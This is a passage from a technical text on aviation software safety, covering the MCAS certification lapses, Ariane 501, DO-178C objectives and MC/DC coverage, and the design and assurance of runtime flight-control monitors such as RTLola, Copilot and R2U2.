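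The extension appeared in Revision D of the requirements, and the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E. The system safety assessment stayed at Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need for an update. This reasoning has some logic, because a given stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed. But the function now had more authority and could act in a part of the flight where pilots were far more likely to encounter it.

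The reviewers found other analyses that Boeing had not reopened:

- Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor was lost and the other was wrong. That was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it did not examine what a single wrong sensor would now do.
- Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, on the assumption that the crew would fully re-trim the airplane after each.
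- Nobody made a complete assessment of the crew's workload with a faulty sensor and MCAS acting together.

The NTSB notes that after the change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a motion simulator, and they left its classification unchanged. Boeing told the NTSB that this simulator work had included an activation to maximum authority, but AirlineRatings reports that the Indonesian investigators found no test of the full 2.5 degrees or of repeated activations. In either case, the pilots evaluated the movement without the warnings that would accompany it.

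Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the edition then in force, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some requirements were not traceable and that engineers recorded assumptions in "coordination sheets", separate from the requirements database. Someone who changed a requirement would not see which assumptions depended on it and had no obvious procedure for checking that they still held.

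The same fragmentation made it hard for the FAA to notice the problem. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing had sent the FAA no documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power (*Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not.

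Three validation steps could have caught the fault. A simulation that started with a broken sensor would have tested the assumption about pilots under realistic conditions. Reviewing the similarity argument would have meant checking whether MCAS was the same function on the 737 as on the tanker, and the reviewers thought it different enough to count as new. Boeing should also have revisited the hazard assessment after Revision D, because the classification was based on a weaker version of the function.

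Most of these are failures to apply the standard. The assumptions about pilots are harder to classify this way, because Boeing took them from the regulator's guidance. A team could have traced every requirement perfectly and still have inherited them. Christopher Hart, the review's chairman, wrote in his covering letter that compliance with every applicable regulation and standard "does not necessarily ensure safety".

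### What changed after MCAS

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, and it now cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can activate only once unless the problem has completely cleared. Shepardson (2019) reported these main features for Reuters from congressional testimony by the FAA's deputy administrator. The changes address the first two safety issues in the FAA's review of the airplane (FAA, 2021), which were dependence on a single sensor and repeated commands.

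The evidence behind the design also changed. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) reports that an independent board asked Boeing to explain how its airplane-level and system-level hazard assessments fit together, and how bottom-up analysis confirmed them. Boeing also produced an integrated system safety assessment, which the board accepted. The original certification had lacked an assessment of MCAS as one complete function.

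For other airplanes, the NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume a pilot will respond promptly and correctly, the FAA require them to consider every alert the pilot might see. The joint review recommended that regulators evaluate how each change to an existing design affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Neither body could impose its recommendations, but in December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires makers of large airplanes to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. This requirement resolves the gap in disclosure more clearly than the question of how to validate assumptions about pilots.

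### Ariane 501: the same code on a different rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up on its first flight, in June 1996, about 40 seconds after its ignition sequence began. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The program converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The value always fit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster, and the number overflowed. The backup unit ran the same program and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

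The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, but it kept running because of a requirement from Ariane 4. The requirements for the guidance unit did not include the new rocket's trajectory, so nothing in them contradicted the engineers' belief that the old limits still applied. Simulating the unit with the planned trajectory would have revealed the overflow before launch.

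### Whether the cycle freezes requirements too early

Companies that develop new kinds of aircraft may object that the layered cycle suits a manufacturer that already knows what it wants to build. A team that must validate the aircraft's requirements before designing its systems, and the systems' requirements before writing code, has to commit to those requirements when it knows least about the aircraft. A start-up may replace a sensor or a motor controller several times before its design settles. Under a strict sequence, each change is slow and expensive, which discourages changes that would make the aircraft safer.

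The V-model describes how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and a team can go through it many times as long as the final set of evidence is complete and consistent. DO-178C likewise leaves the choice of development model to the applicant. At Volocopter, where hardware and software changed often, Baumeister and colleagues found that the specification of what a monitor should check could stay stable while they adapted its connections to each new environment.

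Late changes to requirements are normal. The problem with MCAS was that the safety assessment was not updated after such a change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that Boeing take a more iterative approach to checking how requirements and hazards affect one another. But each iteration requires someone to find and recheck everything a change affects, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip this work.

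Some evidence suggests that short cycles can work at the highest assurance level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two projects, one run in the traditional sequence and the other with an adapted form of Scrum, a method in which a small team plans, builds and reviews software in cycles of a few weeks. The adaptations included independent testers and documentation writers, people assigned to deal with the certification authority, and a rule that work counted as finished only when it performed its function and met the standard.

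Umer reports that the Scrum project needed 76 percent less effort per requirement, fixed defects 78 percent faster and had less than half the defect density, while meeting the DO-178C objectives for Level A. The project also needed extra verification work because the team repeated many checks in every cycle and often restructured its code.

One successful project is enough to show that a team can combine short cycles with Level A, but a comparison with only one project on each side is weak evidence of how much time or effort other companies would save. Differences in the people, the product or the difficulty of the requirements could account for much of the gap, even if the projects were broadly comparable. Umer, who proposed the method, also evaluated it.

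The comparison has little bearing on the problem in the MCAS case. Defect density and effort per requirement measure how efficiently a team turns requirements into working software, and a project could do well on both while building exactly what a mistaken requirement specifies. When a programmer's discovery in one of these short cycles changes what the system does, the team still has to report the change to the engineers who assessed the hazard, who may work in another department or company on a much slower schedule.

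## What DO-178C requires of software and how it is checked

DO-178C applies once system engineers have assigned a program its requirements and assurance level. The software team takes both as given and must show that the program does what the requirements specify and nothing else. It does this by meeting a list of objectives, each of which is a statement the team must support with evidence, such as that the source code complies with the software architecture.

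DO-178C also describes activities, which are the usual ways of meeting the objectives. An applicant may use different activities if the authority agrees, but EASA expects the applicant to satisfy every objective that applies at the program's level.

### How many objectives apply

| Process | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Checking high-level requirements | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
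| Checking the design | 13 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Checking code and integration | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Testing the executable program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Checking the tests themselves | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Configuration management | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Liaison with the authority | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **71** | **69** | **62** | **26** |
| **Of these, with independence** | **30** | **18** | **5** | **2** |

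Level E has no objectives. Rapita Systems' handbook *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* also gives the total of 71, and counts 43 of them as verification objectives. *Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), goes through the objectives level by level, so the other columns can be checked against it. It names 26 objectives at Level D, and seven at Level B that do not apply at Level C.

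Independence means that someone other than an item's author checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to make developers correct the problems they find. At Levels C and D, only the quality assurance objectives need independence. Level B also requires it for 13 verification objectives, and Level A for 12 more.

The step from Level D to Level C is by far the largest, since the team has to start checking its detailed design and code. Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, though one of them is the most disputed in the standard.

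Older guides give different totals because they describe DO-178B, for which Brosgol and Comar list 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives at Levels A to D. Most of the five objectives that DO-178C adds at Level A are not new work. Two cover data files that configure a program, one covers code that a compiler adds, and two spell out quality assurance duties. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) calls the compiler and quality assurance objectives "hidden" because DO-178B implied them without listing them in its tables.

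### Planning

The team first writes five plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The certification plan matters most to the authority. It describes the program, the team's methods and how the team intends to show compliance. Rapita Systems compares it to a contract. At Level C and above, the team also writes standards for its requirements, design and code, which may include a limit on how complicated a single function can be.

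A team must choose its test methods and tools during planning, before it has any code to test. If the team wants to change them after the authority has accepted the plans, it has to renegotiate the plans.

### From requirements to code

High-level requirements describe what the program should do as seen from the rest of the system. For example, a requirement based on the Airbus spoiler logic from the Warsaw accident, with one condition added for illustration, could state that the program unlocks the spoilers when the pilot has armed them and either both main landing gears carry enough weight or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.

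At every level, reviewers check that each high-level requirement complies with the system requirements, is accurate, is consistent with the others and can be traced to its source. At Levels A, B and C, they also check that it can be verified, that it follows the team's own standards and that any algorithm in it is accurate. At Levels A and B, they also check that it is compatible with the computer the software will run on.

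The designers then produce an architecture and low-level requirements. The architecture divides the program into components and defines how data and control pass between them. The low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. For example, one might require the program to read the wheel speed every 20 milliseconds and to treat the wheels as turning only after three readings in a row above 72 knots. Waiting for three readings protects against electrical noise but slightly delays the spoilers, and it is not part of the high-level requirement.

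This is a derived requirement even though it has an obvious parent. Pothon explains that DO-178C changed the definition, so a requirement that traces to a higher level still counts as derived if it specifies extra behavior. The designers have to record why the requirement exists and pass it to the safety specialists with that reason.

The architecture may also include partitioning, which keeps programs that share a computer from interfering with one another. DO-178B accepted designs in which partition breaches were "prevented or isolated". The committee deleted "or isolated" because a breach is not an acceptable system state. At Level D, partitioning is the only part of the design that needs checking, presumably because a Level D program may share its computer with a far more critical one.

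At Level C and above, reviewers compare the source code with the low-level requirements and the architecture. They also look for variables with no initial value, arithmetic that can overflow, and code that could run too slowly or use too much memory. Pothon doubts that anyone can still judge timing by reading code, though this was perhaps possible when programmers wrote in assembly language. The committee considered moving the timing check to testing but only added a note that reviews alone may not be enough.

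EASA recommends dealing with such errors earlier. Designers should list the foreseeable ones, such as division by zero or the kind of overflow that destroyed Ariane 501, and write requirements for how the program handles each. For Levels A and B, EASA also recommends considering protection while the program runs, since prior analysis may not be enough.

Integration turns the source code into an executable program and loads it into the target computer, the one that will fly. Some values may be stored in a separate data file. Storing the 72-knot threshold there, for example, would let one program serve two airplane models. The team could then change the file without retesting the whole program, provided it had first shown that the program works for every value in the permitted range and can handle a malformed file.

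### Tests based on requirements

Testers write their tests from the requirements because tests written from the code would tend to confirm what the code already does, including its errors.

Normal-range tests use valid inputs, especially those near a limit. For the spoilers, a tester would try wheel speeds just below, at and just above 72 knots. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a negative speed, missing sensor data or a late reading. Every level requires both kinds of test against the high-level requirements. At Levels A, B and C, the team also tests against the low-level requirements.

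DO-178C requires every robustness test to trace to a requirement, though some teams used to treat these tests as extras with no requirement behind them. If no requirement specifies what the program should do when a wheel sensor stops sending data, the tester has no expected result to test against, and the team has found a gap in its requirements.

The team tests individual components, groups of components, and the complete program in the target computer. Testing there matters because a program that works on an engineer's desktop may behave differently on another processor or with real sensors attached.

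### Structural coverage

How does anyone know when there are enough tests? Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, point out that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality. Engineers therefore measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. DO-178C has three grades:

- **Statement coverage** (Levels A to C). The tests run every statement at least once.
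- **Decision coverage** (Levels A and B). Every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, comes out both true and false, and the tests use every entry and exit point.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage**, or MC/DC (Level A). In addition, every condition within a decision takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the result by itself.

The spoiler rule is a decision with three conditions. Let A mean that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that both gears carry enough weight, and C that the wheels on both gears are turning fast enough. The program unlocks the spoilers if

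A and (B or C).

One test that makes this true is enough to run the statement that unlocks the spoilers. Two tests, one true and one false, give decision coverage, and they could leave B and C unchanged throughout. MC/DC takes four:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
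| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different results, so A affects the result by itself. Likewise, TTF and TFF show that B does, and TFF and TFT show that C does.

Trying every combination would take eight tests. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests and often no more, so the difference grows quickly as conditions are added. With ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

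The original definition of MC/DC required testers to change one condition while holding all the others fixed. That is impossible for an expression such as (A and B) or (A and C), where A appears twice and both copies change together. DO-178C therefore officially allows "masking" MC/DC, in which other conditions may change as long as they cannot affect the result.

### What coverage reveals and what it misses

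Only tests based on requirements count toward coverage, so a tester cannot simply write a test to reach a neglected line. When requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, Brosgol and Comar list four possible reasons:

- **A test is missing.** The team adds it.
- **A requirement is missing.** The code does something useful that nobody specified. The team writes the requirement and tests against it.
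- **The code is dead.** It serves no requirement, and the team removes it.
- **The code is deactivated.** It has a requirement but is not meant to run in this aircraft, for example because it belongs to an option that the airline did not buy. The team shows that nothing can switch it on by accident.

The team also has to check how well the tests exercised the data that components exchange and the order in which they call one another. At Level A, the team also has to find any instructions the compiler added that correspond to nothing in the source code, and verify them separately.

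Software can pass every test with full coverage and still contain serious mistakes. Suppose a programmer writes "either B or C, but not both" where the requirement means "B or C or both". All four tests in the table still pass and achieve full MC/DC. But the spoilers now stay locked whenever the gears carry weight and the wheels are turning, as happens in any ordinary landing.

This mistake is one of many that the four tests could miss. Three conditions have eight combinations, and each combination can give yes or no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Four tests fix four of the eight answers, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules that pass, and 15 of those are wrong. In practice, a tester working from the requirement would surely try an ordinary landing. Coverage is therefore a useful check on requirements-based tests, but it would be dangerous to replace them with it.

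Missing code is harder to notice, because coverage measures only the code that exists. If the programmer forgets about wheel speed and writes "A and B", then TTF, FTF and TFF cover the decision completely and all give the right answer. Only a test of the wheel-speed requirement, here TFT, would expose the omission. Coverage also cannot expose a wrong requirement, as at Warsaw. It reveals even less about a neural network, since almost any input runs all of the network's code and its behavior depends on numbers set in training.

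### Whether the strictest coverage finds faults

MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers considered it difficult and its cost exorbitant. Companies rarely publish their test results, so most of the debate about MC/DC has taken place without data.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the software that controlled the orientation of a small scientific satellite, about 6,000 lines of C with ten operating modes. They first tested the software's functions without looking at the code, then measured MC/DC coverage and added tests to fill the gaps.

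The functional tests found many errors. One threshold was a thousand times too large, and a negative value for the time spent in a mode could send the satellite into the next mode too early. But the coverage measurements showed that these tests had never run much of the error-handling code, such as the response to a faulty magnetometer. The measurements also revealed unreachable code, which the team removed, and a condition left over from an incomplete change to the program.

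Dupuy and Leveson report that the added tests detected important errors that functional testing could not have found, including some that a slightly weaker form of coverage would have missed. The work took about 40 percent of the total testing time.

This is decent evidence that measuring coverage is worthwhile, but weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. The functional tests had not simulated any errors on the link to the sensors, so the error-handling code never ran. A team following DO-178C should have covered much of it with robustness tests. Many of the gaps were whole branches that no test had entered, which decision coverage would have revealed with less effort. The study did not compare the MC/DC tests with an equal number of extra tests chosen another way. It also covered only one program, running on a workstation instead of the satellite's own computer, and Dupuy and Leveson themselves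 call one data point inadequate for definite conclusions.

### Keeping the evidence in order

A test result is of little use if nobody knows which version of the program it came from. Configuration management prevents this by labeling every version of every item, recording each reported problem and change, and keeping old versions so that the team can rebuild them. At agreed points, the team freezes a consistent set of items, called a baseline, and changes anything in it only by creating a new version through a formal process. All six configuration management objectives apply even at Level D.

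The most important items also need a formal review of each change, and higher assurance levels add more items to this list. Under DO-178B, the detailed design at Level C was controlled less strictly than the code based on it. The committee considered this an error and corrected it.

Quality assurance staff check that the team follows its plans. Before approval, they must also confirm that someone has carried out a conformity review, a final check that the evidence is complete and the program matches its records.

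The authority typically reviews a project four times: after planning, during development, during verification and before final approval. The project generally has to pass each review before moving on. The three liaison objectives are the same at all four software levels.

### Tools

Software teams use software tools to write code, run tests and measure coverage. A tool must be qualified, which means the team must have evidence that it can trust the tool, if the tool replaces or reduces work that DO-178C requires and nobody fully checks its output. A compiler usually does not need qualification, because the team tests the compiled program anyway.

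The amount of evidence depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. DO-330, the companion document on tools, sets its own objectives for five qualification levels, from 1 (the strictest) to 5. The table gives the level for each use.

| Use of the tool | Software A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne program, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It could miss an error, and the team also relies on it to drop some other check or safeguard | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
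| It could only miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

According to AdaCore, qualifying a tool at levels 1 to 4 requires roughly the same activities as approving software at Levels A to D. A program that generates Level A code therefore needs about as much scrutiny as the code itself would. The same applies to a program that generates a runtime monitor, if nobody checks the monitor separately. Qualifying a tool is worth the cost mainly when a company can use it on many projects.

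The middle row was new in DO-178C. Suppose a tool proves that a program can never run out of stack, the memory it uses for temporary data, and the team then removes the program's own checks for that problem. If the tool is wrong, the program can run out of stack with no check to catch it. EASA makes applicants requalify older verification tools for this use at Levels A and B if they want to declare compliance with DO-178C.

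### Models, object-oriented code and formal proof

Three supplements adapt the objectives to particular techniques. An applicant applies them together with DO-178C, never alone.

**Models (DO-331).** Engineers often design control software as a diagram that a computer can simulate. DO-331 lets them use simulation in place of some reviews and analyses if they show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. EASA also asks for a detailed justification for each objective they plan to meet this way.

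**Object-oriented code (DO-332).** In this style of programming, one instruction can run different code depending on the type of data it receives, so a test that runs the instruction once may miss most of what it can do. The supplement adds guidance for this behavior and related features, such as memory that a program claims and releases as it runs.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows an applicant to use mathematical proof for some objectives that would otherwise need tests or reviews. A proof can cover every possible input at once. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, about 18 billion billion, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

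Before the supplement existed, researchers at the University of York and the defense company QinetiQ had worked on arguments that proofs could be at least as convincing as tests as evidence. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee's formal methods group considered these researchers' unpublished results. It is hard to show that a proof replaces everything a test did. A test on the target computer also exercises the compiler and the processor, which a proof about the source code does not cover. Without tests, the team also has no coverage to measure, so it needs another way to find missing requirements and surplus code.

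### The argument nobody had written down

DO-178C contains objectives but no overall argument that a program which meets them is safe enough. Between 2012 and 2018, NASA researchers, including Holloway, tried to reconstruct that argument for the FAA. Brosgol and Comar record that Holloway had told the committee in 2005 that a mostly prescriptive standard like DO-178B was increasingly difficult to justify on technical grounds.

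The two researchers kept to the wording of the standard, did not guess at reasons it omitted, and finished the reconstruction before judging it. They worked upward from Level D and drew each argument as a diagram, with a conclusion at the top and evidence at the bottom.

The main argument is that if the high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements, and the executable program satisfies the high-level requirements, then the program performs its function at an acceptable level of safety. This conclusion about safety follows from premises about correctness only because a separate safety process is supposed to have put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. Holloway and Graydon suspect that some critics of DO-178C have never noticed this dependence. They also wonder whether the safety process and the software process can stay separate as software takes over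 more functions.

A second argument justifies confidence in the first, and it contains most of the planning, configuration management and quality assurance objectives. In this analysis, it also includes low-level requirements and structural coverage. All the differences between Levels A and B are in this second argument, so Level A requires the applicant to provide better grounds for believing the claims made at Level B, but adds no claims about the program's behavior.

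The reconstruction revealed that no objective directly requires anyone to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. It also revealed that in many places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why a given set of objectives is enough. For example, Level D requires three checks on the high-level requirements and Level C requires six, but the researchers found no stated reason for either number.

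The supporting document contains a rationale for the objectives. Pothon writes that the committee meant to finish it early to help settle debates about the main text, but finished too late for that. According to Holloway and Graydon, members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but often disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each should apply to.

Reviewers inside and outside the FAA, including its former chief scientist for software, checked the reconstruction and raised no strong doubts about its accuracy. Holloway and Graydon judged the main argument generally adequate, but found that they could not assess the supporting arguments without the details of a real project, and they did not examine one. They also declined to quantify the argument's strength because the standard gives no figures for it.

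Holloway and Graydon suggest that the missing reasons may help explain why applicants report different treatment from different assessors. The lack of stated reasons also makes new techniques harder to justify. To show that a new method is as good as an existing objective, an applicant has to know what that objective was meant to achieve, and the people who wrote it may not have agreed on that.

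## Runtime monitors and how a monitor is itself assured

Developers produce nearly all the evidence required by DO-178C before the software enters passenger service. A runtime monitor checks a stated property while the system runs. To specify one, engineers choose the signals it reads, the property those signals must satisfy over time, and when it gives a verdict, which may be whenever new data arrive or at fixed intervals. The verdict can depend only on data the monitor has already received.

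A runtime monitor differs from a test, a static proof and a built-in hardware check. In a test, an engineer chooses the inputs in advance and knows the right answer to each. A monitor's inputs come from the flight, and it usually has no right answer to compare with, only a property that every acceptable answer shares. A static proof covers every possible run of a program in advance but relies on a description of the program and its surroundings, whereas a monitor checks only the actual run, including any sensor faults the description left out. A built-in hardware check, such as a memory test at power-up, can show that the computer is working but not that the program's requirements are safe.

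A redundant channel does the same job as the channel it backs up, so it can take over. A monitor only has to recognize an unacceptable result, which is usually much simpler than producing a good one. For example, it is easier to detect that an airplane has banked past 70 degrees than to fly it.

This difference matters most for mistakes in requirements, which redundant channels can share. Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024) note in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* that even when a fly-by-wire airplane compares two differently written programs, both are usually based on the same requirements. A monitor with its own requirements can catch a mistake in the shared ones, though it can also introduce new mistakes. Hu and Seiler (2014) note that fault detection based on a mathematical model has failure modes that duplicated hardware does not.

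### What a monitor can watch

In the runtime assurance standard from ASTM International (2021), a safety monitor watches a complex function, its effect on the system, or both. Watching the function's commands reveals a problem sooner, because the aircraft takes time to respond to them. Watching the aircraft shows directly how dangerous the situation is. *Validation Activities for Flight Control Law Monitors*, by Hübener, Arnold and colleagues, adds that a monitor that watches the aircraft is naturally more independent of the program it checks.

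Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, sort properties by the same levels that engineers use for requirements.

| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second. |
| System | Several related items | The change in speed over one second matches the accelerometer readings for that second. |
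| Item | One sensor or program | The lidar produces a reading every second. |

They add two levels above these, for the mission (reach the waypoints in order) and the operation (stay inside the permitted area). An item-level check cannot catch a reading that is wrong but plausible. The redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX relies on a system-level property, the agreement between two angle-of-attack sensors.

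Some properties are impossible to monitor. "The aircraft eventually lands" is one that no flight can be seen to violate, because the landing might always come later. Adding a deadline solves the problem. One rule for a NASA test aircraft required it to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command:

always (takeoff command → within 0 to 40 seconds, altitude ≥ 600 feet).

A monitor can now detect a violation, but in general only when the 40 seconds have run out.

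### Missed violations, false alarms and delay

Sensors are noisy and air is turbulent, so a monitor that raises an alarm at the first odd reading will raise many false alarms. The two main ways to reduce them are to raise the threshold or to lengthen the confirmation time, which is how long a violation must last before the monitor reports it. With either change, the monitor misses more real failures or reports them later. The total time to detect a failure, confirm it and react must be less than the time the failure takes to become dangerous.

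SAE International's *ARP6539 Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development* (2017) describes a process for developing and approving monitors in complex flight control systems. According to Torens and colleagues, the process centers on analyzing the monitor's performance, in which engineers check that it resists nuisance alarms and account for confirmation and reaction times.

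An EASA project shows how hard this balance is. Hübener, Luckner and Weber built 24 simple monitors for a simulated regional jet's flight control laws, the rules that turn a pilot's inputs into control-surface movements. They ran 857 simulations with a deliberate failure and 1,348 without one. Many of the failure-free runs included gusts, turbulence or violent maneuvers. Together the monitors caught every instance of 17 of the 26 kinds of failure.

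In the most troublesome failure, a protection function switched on by mistake and the airplane stopped responding to the pilot's pitch commands. Only one monitor detected this failure, and it did so in only 37.5 percent of runs. That monitor checks whether the nose moves the way the pilot asked, and it also gave false alarms in 15.5 percent of the simulations of normal operation. Another monitor could have detected the failure with a lower threshold, but it would have given more false alarms. Confirmation times also caused problems, because several monitors work only in normal flight and failures often pushed the airplane out of normal flight before the confirmation time had passed.

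How many false alarms are too many depends on how often the conditions that cause them occur. The project aimed for at most one false alarm in 10 million flight hours and accepted one in 100,000 for a first study. Its strongest gust occurs about once in 70,000 hours. The monitor that limits the angle of attack gave a false alarm in 21.6 percent of those gusts, so they alone contribute

0.216 / 70,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ false alarms per hour,

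which is acceptable for the study but about 30 times the goal.

The project's final report, Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024), concludes that adequate detection is achievable and that avoiding false alarms is harder. The detection rates warrant some caution because the researchers had to invent the failures. They found no documented accident or incident that they could tie directly to an error in flight control laws.

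### Writing a property as streams

RTLola is a language for specifying monitors. Its basic unit is the stream, a sequence of values over time. Input streams carry data from the system, and equations turn them into output streams. A trigger is a condition on these streams that raises an alarm when it becomes true.

This short specification is adapted from Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, who developed monitors for an unmanned research helicopter:

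```
input altitude : Float32
output average @1Hz := altitude.aggregate(over: 2min, using: avg)
output gap := abs(altitude - average.hold(or: altitude))
trigger gap > 50.0 "Altitude far from recent average"
```

The first line declares the altimeter readings. The second computes, once per second, their average over the last two minutes. The third takes the difference between each new reading and the latest average, or zero if there is no average yet. The last raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 50. Baumeister and colleagues give no unit, so we treat the readings as meters.

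The specification is meant to catch suspicious jumps, and it does raise the alarm when a reading leaps by 60 meters in level flight, but it also raises the alarm during ordinary climbs. When an aircraft climbs steadily at r meters per second, its average altitude over the last 120 seconds equals its altitude 60 seconds ago, so the gap between its current altitude and that average is 60r meters. Any sustained climb faster than 0.83 meters per second therefore raises the alarm. The monitor also misses a faulty altimeter that drifts by half a meter per second in level flight, because the gap never exceeds 30 meters. These thresholds might suit a survey flight at constant height, but few other flights.

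The monitor also misses an altimeter that stops sending data, because it computes the gap only when a new reading arrives. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a stream that the monitor evaluates on its own clock. One of the helicopter's triggers checked every second whether at least ten GPS readings had arrived in the previous three seconds. However, the helicopter's monitor could deliver such an alarm only when it next received data, so a total loss of data would have held back the alarm.

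### Knowing the memory in advance

RTLola's software calculates the most memory a monitor could need before the monitor is run, because a monitor that runs out of memory in flight can't do its job. The software builds a graph of which streams depend on which others and how many past values each equation uses. If no equation uses more than the last three values of a stream, the monitor has to store only those three. The software rejects a specification in which two streams each need the other's current value, because neither could be computed first. A stream may use its own past values, as a running total does.

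Averaging over a time window requires another technique to save memory. An altimeter that reports 100 times a second produces 12,000 readings in two minutes. The monitor can keep a sum and a count for each second, 120 pairs in all, and compute the average from those instead of storing every reading. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a median cannot be computed from partial results in this way, so the monitor would have to store every reading. None of the helicopter's three specifications needed more than 600 bytes of memory.

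There is no fixed limit if the monitor creates new streams as it runs, for example one set for each nearby aircraft. To certify such a monitor, a team would probably have to cap the number of aircraft and specify what happens when more appear.

### Copilot and R2U2

NASA's Copilot also uses streams, but they all advance together, one step at a time, whereas RTLola accepts inputs that arrive at different times. Engineers write Copilot specifications inside the programming language Haskell, and a compiler turns them into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. NASA has used Copilot on experimental drones and rovers.

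R2U2 uses rules written in temporal logic, like the takeoff rule above. Its developers first built it for an electric NASA research aircraft and have since adapted it for a humanoid robot and the Lunar Gateway space station project. It runs on a reconfigurable chip or as software, and can pass its verdicts to a probability model that assesses the system's health.

Temporal logic expresses deadlines and the order of events compactly, but it is clumsier for averages and other statistics. It works with statements that are true or false, so something else must first turn sensor readings into such statements. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that no language covers every type of property. They also warn that most tools are academic and still changing, which is a drawback for a manufacturer that has to maintain an aircraft for decades.

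### Checking a position that another aircraft reports

The detect-and-avoid monitor introduced earlier lets the ADS-B and active-sensor ranges differ by up to 0.25 nautical miles. To see why two honest sensors might disagree at all, consider the errors that DO-365B, the edition that Torens and colleagues use, allows for:

| Source of error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Own position | 185 m |
| Other aircraft's position | 185 m |
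| Range measured by the active sensor | 69 m |
| Delay in own position data | 77 m |
| Delay in the other aircraft's data | 185 m |
| Other processing | 145 m |

If the errors are independent, they rarely all reach their limits in the same direction, so engineers combine them as a root sum of squares:

√(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 185² + 145²) ≈ 367 m,

or about 0.2 nautical miles. Simple addition would give 846 meters, and a monitor that had to tolerate that much would accept many more false positions.

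The same error sets the limit for bearing, the direction to the other aircraft. Suppose the position is off by 0.2 nautical miles sideways and the aircraft is also 0.2 nautical miles closer than its range R suggests. The bearing is then wrong by

arctan(0.2 / (R − 0.2)).

| Range beyond (nautical miles) | Formula | Limit in DO-365B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.8° | 0.8° |
| 8 | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| 5 | 2.4° | 2.4° |
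| 2 | 6.3° | 6.3° |
| 1 | 14° | 14° |
| 0.5 | 34° | 42° |

The formula is unreliable below 1 nautical mile, where the error is nearly as large as the range. This may explain the mismatch in the last row.

Suppose a broadcast puts an aircraft 2.5 nautical miles away at a bearing of 30 degrees, and the active sensor finds it at 2.4 nautical miles and 40 degrees. The ranges are close enough, but a 10-degree difference in bearing is too large at that distance, so the monitor does not validate the track. At 1.5 nautical miles, it would accept the same difference in bearing.

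The standard assumes a closing speed of up to 600 knots, so two aircraft can come about 1.7 nautical miles closer in the ten seconds between validations.

### The monitor as flight software

A monitor that protects a critical function is itself critical. Torens and colleagues state that it needs the highest assurance level required of the function, even when using it allows a lower level for the complicated program it monitors. They examined how a monitor written in RTLola could meet the objectives of DO-178C.

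Take the requirement to validate each ADS-B track every ten seconds. In plain English, it is a high-level requirement with an identification number, 3. An engineer translates it into RTLola, which serves as the low-level requirement:

```
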